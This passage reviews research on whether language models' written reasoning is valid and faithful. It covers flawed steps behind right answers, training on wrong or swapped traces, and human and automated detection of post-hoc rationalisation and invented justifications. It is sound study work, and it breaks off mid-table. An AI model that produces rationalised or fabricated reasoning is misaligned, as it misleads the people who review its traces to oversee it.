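Good reasoning can also end in an answer that really is wrong. Ansari and colleagues describe a question asking for the sum of three symmetry factors. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the factors to be 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead. An expert could reasonably rate nearly all of the derivation highly, but it would fail a strict validity check.

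### Why most of the errors did not matter

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues classified the 24 errors behind right answers by their role in the solution.

| Role of the error | Traces |
|---|---|
| The model repaired it, or made it while exploring an idea | 8 |
| It concerned a claim that the answer didn't need | 7 |
| It was a numerical or algebraic slip that left the answer unchanged | 7 |
| It was part of the argument for the answer | 2 |

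One of the last two traces was for a question about how a mute changes certain properties of a violin, including whether a resonance frequency rises or falls. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases. The frequency actually falls because the mute adds mass.

The other question was how many eigenvalues of a certain kind lie below 14. The model reasoned that the nonzero ones come in identical pairs, so it counted one pair plus the zero eigenvalue, for a total of three. The two nonzero values actually differ, at about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the answer was still right.

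The number is small for two likely reasons. The labelling rule counts any false statement, including many harmless ones. Also, a mistake in an essential step usually makes an exact answer wrong, which puts the trace among the 83 instead of the 24. The errors left in traces with right answers are therefore mostly ones that did not affect the answer.

Two of 154 right answers is 1.3%, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 4.6% if the traces were independent. The interval should be wider because three traces share each question. The set can establish that right answers with bad arguments occur, but it is too small to measure how common they are or how well judges detect them. The labels are also less certain for this group, since the lead author adjudicated 16 of the 24. Labellers who knew that an answer was right may have missed other errors.

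### Different rules for faulty reasoning

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found a very different mix of errors. With the help of four annotators, they classified 131 flaws in right-answer solutions from a small mathematics model trained with rewards for final answers only. Only 15 were errors that didn't affect the answer. Other flaws included ignoring a condition on an operation (34), reaching the right number by coincidence (22) and generalising from a few cases (21). An example of coincidence is cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

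Part of the difference comes from how the studies define an error. Testing a formula for *n* = 1, 2 and 3 and then assuming it always holds is bad mathematics, but if the formula is true, the solution may contain no false statement. Such a solution would often pass under the physicists' rule. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses another rule, which counts missing steps as faults but lets annotators ignore minor errors that don't affect the answer. Most of the 24 physics traces would probably not count as faulty under that rule. A figure for how often right answers have faulty reasoning is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

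Mang and colleagues' "miracle steps", another 21 of the flaws, also bear on faithfulness. In these, the correct result suddenly appears after reasoning that doesn't lead to it. The researchers made the model answer without a trace and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. The researchers suggest that the model partly remembered the answers from training. If so, an expert who notices an unexplained jump has a clue that the written steps didn't produce the answer. But 64 guesses give the model many chances to include the right answer, and the experiment doesn't show where the answer came from in any particular trace.

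More capable models also reached right answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues selected 32 questions for which the small model had unsound reasoning behind every right answer. GPT-5's reasoning was unsound for 4 of its 29 right answers, and o4-mini's for 12 of 25. These rates would presumably be lower on questions not selected this way.

### Expert grades for proofs

Proofs allow a stricter test because the reasoning is itself the answer. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 graders who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it marked 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect.

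Two graders marked about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of those. If each grader independently makes a mistake with probability *p*, then

0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

which gives *p* ≈ 5%. This could be too optimistic, because most disagreements arose when one grader overlooked an error, and an error that both overlooked would have counted as agreement.

Dekoninck and colleagues had graders check whether solutions that reached the right answer to a competition problem also gave a valid proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar accuracy on final answers, but requiring a valid proof as well reduced Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how often their reasoning justifies the answer.

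The best model judges did nearly as well as people on this task. GPT-5's verdicts matched the human labels for 89.3% of a test set. Giving judges the official solution made little difference, changing their accuracy by between -2.7 and +4.7 percentage points. This contrasts with the physics results, possibly because a proof problem usually states the conclusion in the question, so the official solution contains no separate answer for the judge to match.

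Harder mathematics makes expert grades less certain. Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) asked mathematicians to write research-level problems for *IMProofBench* and grade models' proofs from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a full solution). Graders who marked the same proof gave identical scores 56.2% of the time and were within one point of each other 89.6% of the time.

Many of the problems also had follow-up questions with definite answers. Scores on these correlated with the proof grades at 0.51. Disagreement between graders would have lowered the correlation, but it is probably also lower because a model can answer a follow-up question without proving the general result. GPT-5.4, the best model, scored 75% on the follow-up questions and gave complete proofs for an estimated 49% of the problems, though the two figures cover different sets of problems.

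Schmitt and colleagues also found that mistakes were often hard to spot. A model would typically make one false claim or convenient assumption in an otherwise careful proof, and might introduce it as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes took the same unjustified shortcut, so comparing their proofs could give a reader false confidence. In Dekoninck and colleagues' data, models admitted that they couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions.

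Under these conditions, fluent presentation is a poor guide to validity. Some model judges are particularly lenient. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports that model judges of university-level proofs tended not to give a zero to coherent mathematics, even when it was unrelated to the problem.

An automatic grader can still be useful for comparing models. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), experts and a model judge graded 840 solutions from 14 models. The models' average scores from the experts and the judge correlated at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. But the averages don't show errors on individual proofs, and the paper recommends that people check those grades.

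### Reasoning scores for doctors and a chatbot

An early comparison of reasoning scores and mistakes came from medicine. In *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024), Stephanie Cabral, Adam Rodman and colleagues used the revised-IDEA score, a ten-point scale for assessing how doctors reason about a case. According to Mitchell's *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (2024), 21 senior doctors and 18 residents (doctors in specialist training) each worked through one of 20 cases in four stages and justified their possible diagnoses. GPT-4 worked through all 20.

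The medical news site MDedge gives the rates of incorrect reasoning, and HealthDay's *ChatGPT Capable of Clinical Reasoning* (2024) gives the scores.

| | Median reasoning score | Range | Responses with incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10 | 9–10 | 13.8% |
| Senior doctors | 9 | 6–10 | 12.5% |
| Residents | 8 | 4–9 | 2.8% |

GPT-4 had the highest reasoning scores and the highest rate of incorrect reasoning, while residents had the lowest of both. GPT-4 and the doctors had similar diagnostic accuracy. A group can therefore score well on a respected reasoning scale without reasoning more correctly, though three groups are too few to establish that better-scoring write-ups contain more mistakes. GPT-4's scores also varied by only one point, so they could do little to distinguish its right diagnoses from its wrong ones.

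This 2023 version of GPT-4 is outdated, but ratings of later models have also clustered near the top of the scale. In *Intelligence without intuition*, expert clinicians assessed how Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about patients with low-back pain. For the initial diagnosis, all three models had a median score of 9 ("proficient") for conceptual reasoning. In their qualitative assessments, the experts still found weaknesses in the models' logical coherence and intuition.

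## Training experiments with traces that a program can check

The physicists who labelled solutions often disagreed about where an error lay, and they could study only the errors that models happened to make. A training experiment avoids both problems. Researchers choose a task in which a program can verify every step, then train one model on valid traces and another on deliberately wrong ones. Both models get the same questions and correct answers. If models benefit from traces because the reasoning is valid, the second model should do much worse.

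### Search records from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a correct path, and a trace of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had explored the maze cell by cell. A program replayed the traces that the trained model wrote and rejected any with errors such as entering a wall. For a second model, the researchers shuffled the training traces so that each maze came with the trace from a different maze.

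On new mazes of the type used in training, the model trained on valid traces found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those paths came with a valid trace. The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but it found a correct path 83.3% of the time. A model trained without traces found one 10.0% of the time. Writing a trace therefore greatly improved accuracy, even when the trace had nothing to do with the maze.

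Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that it matters more for traces to be consistent than to be meaningful. In a smaller version of the experiment, swapping a few of the traces lowered accuracy, but it recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%.

### How a program checks a word problem

A search record is not much like an argument. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* using iGSM, a program that generates school-level word problems and keeps a graph of the dependencies between their quantities.

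In one example, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the marsh contains. Numbers wrap around at 23, as hours on a clock do at 12. A valid trace calculates that the marsh has 21 manatees with 21 glands each. It then adds 21 + 18 = 39, which wraps around to 16 organs per manatee, and multiplies 21 × 16 = 336, which wraps around to the answer, 14.

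A trace is valid if it passes four checks:

- it defines every quantity before using it
- each step uses exactly the inputs that the graph prescribes
- the arithmetic is right
- the last step defines the quantity in the question

The second check would fail a trace that added the number of manatees, rather than the number of glands, to 18, even though both numbers are 21. But the program doesn't check how a step combines its inputs, so a trace that multiplies the wrong pairs of numbers can pass and still end in a wrong answer.

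### Deeper problems

Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model (124 million parameters) from scratch on problems needing up to 15 operations, using only valid traces with no unnecessary steps. They tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several depths. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their published counts.

| Operations | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace | Accuracy when the trace is valid | Accuracy when the trace is invalid |
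|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 41% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 96.0% | 32% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 93.7% | 32% |

On familiar problems, right answers almost always came with a valid trace. On problems with 23 operations, nearly a third of right answers had an invalid trace. Training the model for twice as long barely changed this.

Puduppully and colleagues conclude that validity and correctness become less closely linked as problems get deeper, but this applies mainly to inferring validity from a right answer. Validity still predicted correctness well at 23 operations, where 94% of valid traces had right answers, compared with 32% of invalid ones. As a yes-or-no predictor of correctness, validity has an AUROC of 0.79 at 15 operations (an imprecise figure, because the model got only 49 of those problems wrong), 0.87 at 20 and 0.81 at 23. The model answered each problem once,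 so some of this relationship could come from differences in difficulty between problems of the same depth.

A reader would have missed many of the invalid traces. On problems with 23 operations, 750 invalid traces came with right answers. Of these, 384 passed every check that needs only the trace itself and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. None of the 750 failed because of an arithmetic error, so checking the arithmetic would not have exposed any of them.

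Most of the hidden errors were harmless. In 377 traces, a step used the wrong inputs. In 234 of these, the wrong input or its result happened to have the same value as the right one, and in another 119 the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. The physicists also found that most errors behind right answers didn't affect the answer. But errors in iGSM are unusually likely to leave the answer unchanged, because there are only 23 possible values and many quantities are zero. A program that always answered zero would get about 15% of the problems right.

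### Scrambled and swapped traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces in which they had put all the words and symbols of the opening sentences in random order and left the later sentences intact. They trained other models on traces that belonged to different problems, or on answers alone. The table gives each model's accuracy.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
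|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| All scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model trained on traces with 10% of the sentences scrambled was as accurate as the one trained on valid traces, although none of its traces passed the checker. It learned to write a scrambled block followed by normal sentences. The block alone made the trace fail, but about four-fifths of the text was still in order. Scrambling the first sentence of a trace loses little because that sentence can't depend on any earlier result, and the block still contained the names and values that later steps needed.

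The 30% result is better evidence that an invalid trace can be useful. At 15 operations, that model got 75% of the problems right, compared with 25% for the model that wrote no trace. A checker that passes or fails whole traces can't distinguish a partly readable but useful trace from a worthless one.

The model trained on other problems' traces wrote worthless ones. Asked how many bones a shark has, it wrote about the ingredients of canned peas and canned broth, then correctly answered 11. It got 82% of the problems within the training range right, while the model with no trace got 88%. Both did well on short problems, but on long ones they scored close to what always answering zero would score.

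In the mazes, by contrast, swapped traces raised accuracy from 10% to 83%. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes differed in layout, whereas harder word problems require more successive computations. If so, a trace's content would matter most when the model can't do the work without writing it down, as the theoretical results on necessary traces predict. This explains why swapped traces failed on long word problems, but not why they worked so much better than no traces in the mazes.

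### Where relevance comes from

One criterion of a good argument is that every premise is relevant. The model trained on valid traces seemed to meet this criterion very well, since 99.9% of its traces at 15 operations contained no unnecessary quantities. Earlier researchers had taken this as evidence that models plan which quantities they need.

Puduppully and colleagues tested this by training another model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, needed or not. Only 40% of this second model's traces had no unnecessary quantities, and 38% of the problems contained none. They also gave the original model familiar problems with a different question at the end. At 20 operations, the share of correct answers whose traces included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant information. Nearly all the extra steps were part of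 calculating the answer to the original question.

Much of the model's tendency to stick to relevant steps therefore came from the style of its training data. Irrelevant steps didn't always hurt accuracy. Two models trained to calculate everything got 87% and 90% of the 15-operation problems right, well below the usual 99%. But on 23-operation problems they scored 69% and 67%, compared with 58% and 47% for two models trained on traces with only the necessary steps. This advantage is uncertain because accuracy on 23-operation problems varies a lot between training runs.

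### Right answers taught with wrong traces

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned pretrained language models to answer questions about a supplied text. Each trace had two steps, classifying the question and picking out the relevant facts.

One text lists the employers of Morus Hasratyan, and the question is where else he worked while at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The correct trace classifies the time relation as "during" and cites his job at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. For the incorrect traces, the researchers chose a wrong category and wrong facts but kept the right answer. After training on the incorrect traces, a small Llama model classified the relation as "overlap", cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, and still correctly answered that he had worked at the museum.

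The table gives the accuracy of the final answers on three sets of questions. CoTemp QA is about overlapping periods of time, MARCO contains real search queries, and bAbI tests simple deductions.

| Questions and model | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
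| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Correct traces led to better answers than incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons and worse answers in the other three. On CoTemp QA, the advantage of incorrect traces disappeared with the largest model. Bhambri and colleagues reasonably conclude that correct traces don't guarantee better answers.

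However, the experiment is a weak test of whether the content of a trace matters. In five of the seven comparisons, models trained with no trace did better than those trained on correct traces, so they evidently didn't need the traces to answer. The traces from the two kinds of training also differed less than intended. On CoTemp QA, the small Llama model picked the right facts 79% of the time after training on correct traces and 74% after training on incorrect ones. On MARCO, both models picked the right facts more often after training on incorrect traces.

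Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether trace accuracy and answer accuracy were statistically independent, and found no significant relationship in either small model. They ran this test only on models trained on examples in which the trace was always wrong and the answer always right, so one would expect a weak relationship. The test can't show whether trace validity predicts correctness in models trained normally.

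### The traces that readers prefer

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), by the same three researchers, tests whether the traces that help models most are also the easiest to read. The researchers fine-tuned four models on each of several kinds of trace for CoTemp QA. Some came from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model whose traces are long and often change direction. Others were summaries and explanations of those traces, written by GPT-4o-mini. The rest were the correct two-step traces from the earlier experiment.

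They then recruited 100 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and split them into four groups of 25. Each group saw only one kind of trace. Participants read five questions with the model's answer and trace, and rated six statements about each trace from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At the end, they rated how demanding the task was, also out of five, using questions from NASA's workload scale.

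| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Correct two-step traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me see why the model concluded this | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| It had no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
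| It was consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

R1's traces scored worst on every question, but training on them produced the most accurate answers in every model except Qwen3-8B, or three of the four. The correct two-step traces scored best on all six statements, but models trained on them were among the least accurate. Ratings of these two kinds of trace differed by a statistically significant amount on every scale. The paper calls the scores medians, though figures such as 3.48 look more like averages.

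A developer who selected training data by how readable people found it would have chosen poorly here. But the study can't show that readability itself is harmful, because the traces also differed in length and content. R1's traces work through the dates of each job, while the two-step traces state a category and a fact without showing how to find either. A model probably learns more from R1's fuller traces, and a participant who reads five of them will find the task more tiring.

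The paper uses the statements about gaps and consistency with the facts to measure faithfulness, but participants rated them from the text alone, so the ratings are closer to a measure of plausibility.

### Larger models and other kinds of error

The main experiments used models of at most eight billion parameters on narrow tasks. They also share an author, Subbarao Kambhampati, so they aren't fully independent. Evidence from other groups supports some of the results and limits others.

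Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, sampled 48,000 solutions to competition-style mathematics problems from Qwen3-4B. They trained some models only on solutions with right answers and others only on solutions with wrong answers. On mathematics benchmarks, the models trained on wrong answers were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on right ones. They also improved on the problems whose wrong answers they had seen. One model's accuracy on those problems rose from about 13% to 35%, close to the 36% it reached after training on right answers. Yu and colleagues believe that models mainly learn habits such as breaking a problem into steps. But a solution with a wrong answer can still consist mostly of valid steps, so this is a much milder change than swapping whole traces.

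Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, found that fine-tuned models tolerated many isolated errors in their training traces but coped much less well with errors that carried through to later steps. *EntroCoT* (2026) reports that training on traces with right answers but wrong steps worsens performance in mathematics, and that filtering the training data improves accuracy. These results suggest that the quality of training traces can matter.

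Most of these studies used supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Developers also train reasoning models by rewarding right answers. When Valmeekam and colleagues added rewards for right answers to their maze experiments, traces became less valid in one model but not in another. The first model's accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. The second model, trained on a different type of maze, also became more accurate, but its validity stayed at about 98%.

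None of the three main studies measured faithfulness. A model that writes an invalid trace may still have worked out the answer internally, or used the written steps in a way the checker can't detect. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue strongly against reading traces as a model's thoughts, but they accept that the text helps the model and speculate that it serves as a scaffold for fitting the solution.

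Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, measured whether answers depended on the written step. They trained tiny transformers on arithmetic problems such as *a* × *b* − *c*, with the product written out before the final answer. They corrupted some of the numbers in the training data. After training, they replaced the written product with a random number. Models trained on clean data changed their answers to match the altered step. When the written products in the training data were wrong too often, the models learned to ignore them and calculate the answer directly from the question.

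The level of error at which a model stopped following the written step depended on how often the question was corrupted and how much harder the answer was to calculate without that step. With 1% of questions and 10% of written steps corrupted, a model followed the written step early in training but ignored it by the end. Written steps are even less useful to a model trained on swapped traces, because none of what it writes is about the problem. This may explain why the word-problem model counted the shark's bones correctly even though its trace was about canned peas.

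## Annotation studies of faithful and unfaithful traces

Faithfulness can't be checked against an answer key, so some researchers have had people label traces as faithful or unfaithful and then tested which scores predict the labels.

### The labels in FaithCoT-Bench

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 questions each from LogiQA (logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and AQuA (algebra word problems), plus 78 biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them in numbered steps. All four models are now well behind the leading ones.

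Two experts on language models' reasoning read each question, trace and final answer. They were told to judge whether the trace reflected the model's reasoning, not whether the answer was correct. They labelled the traces independently, discussed the cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, and then checked each other's labels. They discarded any trace they still disagreed about.

The annotators recognised two kinds of unfaithful trace. In *post-hoc reasoning*, the model settles on an answer first and then writes steps to justify it. In a *spurious reasoning chain*, the steps look coherent but don't connect the question to the answer. Shen and colleagues listed four signs of each kind. The last column of this table adds the nearest quality from research on arguments and traces.

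| Kind | Sign that the trace is unfaithful | Nearest quality |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | It dwells on the chosen option and neglects the others | Global sufficiency |
| Post-hoc | It barely explains why the other options are wrong | Global sufficiency |
| Post-hoc | It changes earlier conclusions to fit the answer | Coherence |
| Post-hoc | It sounds confident without giving good evidence | Local sufficiency |
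| Spurious | It skips essential steps | Local sufficiency |
| Spurious | It reverses a claim without explanation | Coherence |
| Spurious | Its reasons are weak or irrelevant | Local relevance |
| Spurious | Most of its steps are illogical or irrelevant | Cogency |

Skipped steps were the most common sign of unfaithfulness, at 24% of cases, followed by neglect of the other options, at 20%. Nearly all the signs are also flaws in an argument, so a rating of argument quality should predict the faithfulness labels to some extent, even if it provides no information about the model's computation.

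### What the labels can establish

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning directly, so they use the visible signs as a substitute. Annotators who rely on these signs can miss unfaithful traces and reject faithful ones. They would probably call the hinted bakery trace faithful, because it shows none of the signs. They could also mark a trace unfaithful for skipping steps, even if the model skipped the same steps internally and the trace is accurate.

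The labels on some of the published examples are debatable. One question was what the word "coma" originally stood for. The trace gives the word's origin as the Greek for deep sleep and ends with the correct answer, that it didn't stand for anything. The annotators labelled the trace unfaithful for overturning its earlier reasoning without explanation, but it is hard to find any reasoning in it that was overturned.

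Another question asks for the surname of a New Yorker called Bernie who became famous in the 1980s for a controversial act. The trace correctly picks Goetz, but supports this with an invented incident in which a woman bit a man on the subway. The annotators objected that the trace considers several options without giving a reason for its final choice. The model may well have already associated the name with the question and made up the rest, but we can't confirm this from the text alone.

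Shen and colleagues calculated agreement between the annotators after the discussions and left out the unresolved cases. The resulting Cohen's kappa is high, at 0.81 to 0.97 depending on the set of questions, but it doesn't show how often two people would independently give the same label.

The labels also changed between versions. The paper reports 185 unfaithful traces with right answers among 1,183 traces, while a later release has 107 among 1,303. At least 78 of the 185 must have been relabeled or removed.

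The labels are best understood as expert opinions on whether a trace looks like an honest account of the model's reasoning. They can show which scores agree with the judgments of a careful, suspicious reader, but not which traces reflect the model's actual computation.

### How far wrong answers predict the labels

Angdembay and colleagues divided the later release by whether the final answer was right.

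| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

Of the 340 traces labelled unfaithful, 233 (68.5%) had wrong answers, compared with 281 of the 963 labelled faithful (29.2%). Suppose that a score ignores the reasoning and simply flags every wrong answer. Take one unfaithful and one faithful trace at random, with a tie worth half:

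- It flags only the unfaithful trace with probability 0.685 × 0.708 = 0.485.
- It flags both or neither with probability 0.685 × 0.292 + 0.315 × 0.708 = 0.423.
- The AUROC is 0.485 + ½ × 0.423 ≈ 0.70.

Angdembay and colleagues report 0.696 for the 633 traces on which they could calculate every score they compared. Flagging wrong answers requires an answer key, so it isn't a usable detection method, but it shows that a score can appear to detect unfaithfulness merely by detecting mistakes.

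The link between wrong answers and unfaithful labels has at least two possible explanations. Shen and colleagues suggest that models invent plausible explanations when they lack the knowledge to answer. Alternatively, annotators who could tell that an answer was wrong may have looked harder for faults in the trace. Angdembay and colleagues consider this plausible and accept that it could account for part of the 0.696.

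The effect's size also depends on which version of the labels is used. In the paper's original counts, 204 of 389 unfaithful traces (52%) had wrong answers, compared with 189 of 794 faithful ones (24%). With these counts, the same calculation gives an AUROC of only 0.64.

### A judge's scores on right and wrong answers

Angdembay and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score each trace's unfaithfulness from 0 to 100, which produced the AUROC of 0.782 mentioned earlier. Predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong gave 0.703 on the same traces. Noticing mistakes could still account for much of the judge's AUROC, because in about 58% of the possible pairs of a faithful and an unfaithful trace, one trace has a right answer and the other a wrong one.

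Scoring the right and wrong answers separately removes this advantage. The table gives the judge's AUROC on all 1,303 traces and the AUROC of several automatic scores on the smaller set of 633.

| Score | All traces | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| How far back steps reach for premises | 0.543 | 0.562 | 0.493 |
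| How closely the steps form a single chain | 0.530 | 0.535 | 0.470 |
| Length in steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Effect of removing steps | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |

The judge did well on traces with correct answers, where it couldn't have relied on spotting mistakes in the final answer. However, its prompt defined unfaithfulness much as the annotators' guidelines did, and mentioned steps that don't support the answer. Its AUROC of 0.830 therefore shows that the judge and the two annotators broadly agreed about which texts looked like rationalisations, without inspecting the computation that produced them.

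On wrong answers, the judge often couldn't distinguish an honest mistake from an unfaithful one. Its AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.66 for the traces of any one model, and the pooled figure of 0.679 is higher partly because it mixes models and subjects. The judge did much better on algebra problems, where it scored 0.905 for right answers and 0.880 for wrong ones, than on TruthfulQA, where it scored 0.724 and 0.604. This is probably because a gap in a calculation is easier to see than an invented fact.

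Shen and colleagues compared a judge that looks for mistakes in individual steps with one that assesses whether the whole trace reflects the model's reasoning. The second judge agreed better with the annotators in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, which suggests that the annotators weren't just marking errors. However, the second judge's prompt contained the annotators' definitions, which gave it an advantage.

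### Entailment, premises and length

The automatic scores in the table come closest to measuring sufficiency and relevance without a judge. For sufficiency, Angdembay and colleagues used a small language model trained to recognise whether one sentence follows from others. The model checked whether the question and earlier steps supported each step, and they counted the steps that lacked support. The average strength of support predicted the labels no better than chance (AUROC 0.493).

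The number of unsupported steps did slightly better, but mostly because of trace length. A longer trace has more steps that could fail the check, and unfaithful traces with right answers tended to be longer. When Angdembay and colleagues used the share of unsupported steps instead of the number, the AUROC fell to 0.53 for right answers and 0.51 for wrong ones.

One study mapped which earlier steps each reasoning step used as premises, then measured how closely the map resembled a single chain and how far back the steps reached. Neither measure reliably separated faithful from unfaithful traces. Both capture only the shape of an argument, so a map can look tidy even if every premise in it is irrelevant.

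Sufficiency may still be related to the labels despite the poor results, since skipped steps were the annotators' most common objection. A small entailment model may be unable to determine whether an algebra step or a biomedical claim follows. The experiment shows that low-compute proxies for argument quality can miss nearly everything the annotators noticed.

### Why the step-removal score ran backwards

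The last score in the table measures how much the answer depends on the written steps. A program deletes one step at a time and checks how the model's probability of giving its original answer changes:

score = average over all steps of |P(answer with the full trace) − P(answer without that step)|

Unfaithful traces tended to score higher than faithful ones, although a higher score is meant to indicate a more faithful trace. The AUROC was therefore 0.349, below 0.5. Faithful traces with correct answers had the lowest average score, at 0.23, while the other three groups averaged between 0.37 and 0.41.

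Angdembay and colleagues attribute this to how easily a model can recover from a deletion. If someone deletes the step "38 + 4 = 42" from the sound bakery trace, a model that can solve the problem will add the numbers again and still answer 18. The deletion barely changes the probability, so the trace gets a low score. A model that can't solve the problem on its own relies on the text to reach the answer, so deleting a step changes the probability more.

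To test this explanation, they collected traces in which a hint had changed the model's answer from wrong to right without the trace mentioning it. The score again ranked faithful and unfaithful traces in the wrong order more often than not, with an AUROC of 0.39 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen. But the faithful traces in this comparison came from problems the models had solved without help, where deletions should have the least effect. The result supports the explanation but does not independently validate the human labels.

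Angdembay and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use step removal as a standard for faithfulness unless it agrees with human labels. But if an answer depends heavily on the written steps, the trace is faithful in at least one sense, and the annotators may have been wrong to mark it down. We can't tell which view is right from labels that come from reading the text.

### Signals inside the model

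A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's internal activity. Angdembay and colleagues trained one on Llama's wrong answers, where the automatic text scores had failed, and it reached an AUROC of 0.67 on new traces. The probe and the judge picked up different information. Their scores were almost uncorrelated, and combining them raised the AUROC on these traces to 0.70, from 0.60 for the judge alone.

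They also trained a probe only on data from the hint experiment, without any human labels. When they applied it to the human-labelled wrong answers, its average AUROC across Llama's layers was 0.62, while a text classifier trained on the same data scored 0.48, no better than chance. This suggests that the human labels reflect more than the wording of a trace, but the evidence is weak because the same test failed for Qwen and nobody has identified what the probe detected.

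The researchers trained a third probe on traces in which they had given the model an answer and told it to write a convincing justification. The probe easily detected the rationalisations in that experiment, but it couldn't identify the traces that people had labelled unfaithful. Staged rationalisations may therefore be a poor substitute for the ones that models produce unprompted.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, built a more elaborate detector that compares a map of the model's internal activity with a map of the sentences it wrote. It matched the human labels for 69% to 78% of Llama's traces, depending on the questions. On LogiQA it matched 69% of the labels, while the whole-trace judge from FaithCoT-Bench, which their comparison omitted, had matched 74%. The detector was also trained on the annotators'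 labels, so it could have learned their mistakes.

### Planted errors and deleted steps

Researchers can create the faults themselves instead of relying on annotators' suspicions. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) started with 450 mathematics solutions from Lightman and colleagues' collection of step labels. Human labellers had approved every step in these solutions. A language model then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it sounded natural but no longer followed from the earlier steps.

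Three judges then looked for the errors, either by checking a single step against the steps before it or by searching the whole trace. Mittal and Arike also gave the judges the original solutions to measure false alarms.

| Judge | Single step: errors caught | Single step: false alarms | Whole trace: flagged | Whole trace: right step found | Whole trace: false alarms |
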